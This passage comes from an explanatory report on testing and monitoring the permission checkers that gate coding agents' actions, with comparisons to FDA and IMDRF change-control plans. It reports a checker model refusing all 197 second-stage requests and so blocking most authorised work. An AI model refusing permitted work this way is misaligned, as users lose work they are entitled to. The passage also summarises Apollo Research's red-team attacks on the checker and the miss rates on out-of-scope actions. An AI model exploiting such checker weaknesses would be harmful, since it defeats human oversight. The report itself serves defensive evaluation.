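They argue mainly that a model that uses information about how a hospital works, as well as about the patient's body, will not work equally well everywhere, and perhaps should not. If a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how, given how much patients, care and record-keeping differ. They think Epic implicitly accepted this when it decided to tune its sepsis model to each hospital.

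The hospital would first test the model on its own past records, then run it silently and compare its output with what happened to patients. It would use data from the silent run to tune the model, and repeat the validation over time. Software companies already monitor and retrain their models similarly.

The case for local tests is even stronger for agents, whose permission checkers depend on unwritten rules that differ from team to team. But the proposal is a two-page argument that doesn't set an interval between tests or a minimum number of cases. Both matter when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a team whose agent takes 2,000 actions a week will need almost a year to collect 100 dangerous ones. Repeated tests of the miss rate will therefore usually need a stored collection of dangerous actions. Silent-phase cases used for tuning also can't be used to test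 the tuned version, so it needs testing on later cases.

### Agreeing on the test before the change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to make a new submission before significantly changing a medical device, including software. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get certain changes authorised in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for devices that use AI, recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and their likely effects.

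FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to work faster if sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. A retrained version is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy, so the manufacturer can release it without asking FDA again. Using the system with a different dose of its imaging drug would need a new submission because the plan does not cover that change.

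The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, has since agreed on principles for such plans. Under its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), manufacturers should set numerical acceptance criteria beforehand and have a mechanism to block the release of any change that fails them. They should also monitor the cumulative effect of changes. If a developer lets each new checker be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80%, doubling the miss rate, even though every update passed. The developer can prevent this by comparing each version with the original.

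A plan for an agent might allow a new checker model only if it misses no more than 30 of 300 stored dangerous actions, blocks no more than 20 of 1,000 acceptable ones, and returns a verdict every time. Choosing these limits before seeing the results removes the temptation to excuse a bad result.

The plans work less well when another company controls the model. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Covington (2026), FDA holds that manufacturers must evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model, and asks how they could detect and respond to another company's updates. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists monitoring options that include repeating the original tests against the original thresholds and having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases.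 None of this is settled, since the paper poses 26 questions and is not even draft guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Many agent developers are in the same position as these manufacturers because they rent the model that produces their confidence figure.

### A stronger checker with the old thresholds

In their study of unstated rules, Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the checkers' models. They sent the requests that Claude Code had made to its checker, Claude Sonnet 5, again to both Sonnet 5 and the more capable Claude Opus 5.5. For Opus 5.5, they kept the approval thresholds that Claude Code sets for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 missed 10 of 24 out-of-scope actions, while Opus 5.5 missed one.

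Yang and colleagues attribute the entire drop in misses with Opus 5.5 to refusals. The model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action if the checker gives no verdict. On 224 authorised actions from a separate set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 (10%) to 134 (60%), an increase that a developer who counted only misses would not have seen.

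Because the second stage gave no answer, everything the first stage had flagged stayed blocked. The cause may have been trivial. In another comparison, Opus 5.5 again refused at the second stage when given the original format, and the researchers added a run with one field renamed. This was an experiment, not an update Anthropic released, but a developer who swapped models without retesting could easily make the same mistake.

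Stronger models did not reduce misses for the other two products either. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex's checker and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code's. These differences could be chance, since Claude Code's checker varied by more between runs.

Changing the information given to a checker can also help one model and harm another. Yang and colleagues gave several models the output of earlier commands and details of each target, using the same checking procedure for all of them and without changing the users' requests. Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind Codex's checker, rose from 36% to 53%. An improvement measured on one model may therefore disappear when a developer switches to another.

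### Apollo's attack and retest

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its permission checker. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and advice on how to stop them. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting.

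Apollo retested the checker on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The checker now caught about half of the attacks in this set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement is good evidence that the repair did more than block the attacks Apollo had shared.

Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the unseen attacks with the ones it had used for the repair. Anthropic does not give a separate rate for the unseen set. If the checker missed 12% of that set at first, its miss rate afterwards would be

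0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

By the same calculation, if the repair always caught half of the attacks the checker used to miss but missed 2% of those it used to catch, it would make the checker worse on any kind of attack with an old miss rate below about 4%.

Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate from the retest. After the refusals by Opus 5.5, that would be the first number to check, because a checker can catch more attacks just by blocking more actions overall.

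### Events that call for a retest

Medical rules can go years between tests. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of an ovarian tumour model built with data from patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. One later validation used patients recruited from 2015 to 2019. AI models change much faster. Claude Code's checker ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, and that autumn Yang and colleagues tested a version that ran on Sonnet 5.

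Results can be out of date by the time they are published. In its August announcement, Anthropic compared how well Claude Code and Codex resisted instructions planted by attackers. It acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's checker the week before, which could change the results.

A yearly retest would therefore be too slow for agents. It makes more sense to retest after any change that could affect the rule.

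| Event | What it may change | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | What the confidence figure means, and which actions the agent proposes | Calibration and error rates on the new model's own proposals |
| New checker model | Both error rates, and whether the checker answers at all | Stored dangerous and acceptable actions |
| New tool | The possible actions and the losses from mistakes | The threshold itself, then error rates for that tool |
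| New instruction to the agent or checker | Stated confidence, and what the checker treats as permission | Stored actions, with several wordings |
| New user group | The base rate, users' phrasing and their unstated rules | A silent run on the group's own work |

Stored actions are the quickest test because a developer can replay them through a new checker in hours. They are less useful for testing a new agent, which can give its confidence in the old proposals but may make different ones. A stored set also becomes a less reliable test if a developer keeps adjusting the checker until it passes, because this fits the checker to those cases. The Apollo retest suggests having somebody else hold part of the set and never reveal it.

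Some changes are unannounced, such as when a vendor updates a model but keeps its name. A developer can detect large ones by running a few dozen stored actions every day, and run the full test when one appears.

### Monitoring charts and their delays

Between retests, a developer can plot a few figures each week and investigate when one changes more than chance would explain. The easiest to plot need no labels and include the share of actions blocked, the average confidence, the share of reports just above the threshold and the share of requests that get no verdict. The last of these would have revealed the refusals by Opus 5.5 at once.

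Suppose that a team's agent proposes 300 deletions a week and the rule normally blocks 23.5% of them. The standard deviation of the weekly share is

√(0.235 × 0.765 / 300) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

A common kind of control chart raises an alarm when the share is more than three standard deviations from its normal value, which here means below about 16% or above about 31%. If a new version of the agent reports higher confidence, as in the earlier table, the share falls to 11% and the chart will almost certainly raise an alarm in the first week. If the base rate doubles instead, the share rises only to 27%, and the alarm will take about 15 weeks on average.

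A cumulative sum chart detects such small, lasting changes sooner. Each week, the developer subtracts 23.5% and a small allowance for chance from the share, then adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative. With an allowance of 1.75 percentage points and an alarm at about 9.8 points, the chart would detect the doubled base rate in about six weeks. A second total is needed to detect falls in the share.

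Neither chart shows whether the rule is missing more dangerous deletions than before. To find out, somebody has to check deletions that the rule permitted. Suppose that reviewers check 50 a week, and that the more confident agent has raised the share of permitted deletions that are dangerous from 0.7% to 1.7%. The reviewers will now find about five dangerous deletions every six weeks instead of two. If they raise an alarm when they find eight within 12 weeks, they have about a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. They have about a 79% chance of noticing the change within the 12 weeks, but the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

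Rarer failures take much longer to appear. If a new fault causes one disaster in 10,000 actions, it takes about 30,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At 300 actions a week, that is almost two years. An action's outcome may also take time to emerge. If a deletion counts as dangerous when somebody wants the branch within 90 days, nobody can be sure that this week's deletions were safe until three months from now. A chart that shows no problems is therefore weak evidence about rare disasters, and replaying stored dangerous actions before each release is a better safeguard.

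### When the rule changes its own data

A rule's error rates are hard to measure because no one can see what a blocked action would have done. A rule that works can also look unnecessary because it changes what people and agents do.

Suppose that each block prompts a team to write down which branches the agent may touch, and that dangerous proposals fall from 50 to 10 per 1,000. With the same error rates, the rule now stops 9 dangerous deletions and 198 acceptable ones, so the share of its blocks that are justified drops from 19% to 4%. The rule can still save time overall, though a manager who saw only that figure might switch it off. If a needless question takes 2 minutes and stopping a dangerous deletion saves 358 minutes, the 9 justified blocks save 3,222 minutes and the 198 needless ones take 396.

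Updating a rule using outcomes that the rule itself influenced can do damage. Suppose an agent asks before deleting any unmerged branch, and users make a backup before they approve. Hardly any of these deletions then destroy work. A developer who refits the rule to these outcomes will conclude that unmerged branches are safe to delete, and the agent will stop asking about them under the new rule. Without the prompt, users will stop making backups, and deletions will destroy work again.

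To avoid this, the software should record what happened after each question, including any backup, and reviewers should judge whether the deletion would have lost work without the backup. The developer could also keep some randomly chosen teams on the old arrangement for a while, as in a stepped-wedge trial. For actions that are easy to undo, the software could skip the rule in a small random share of cases to show how often the agent is wrong without it.
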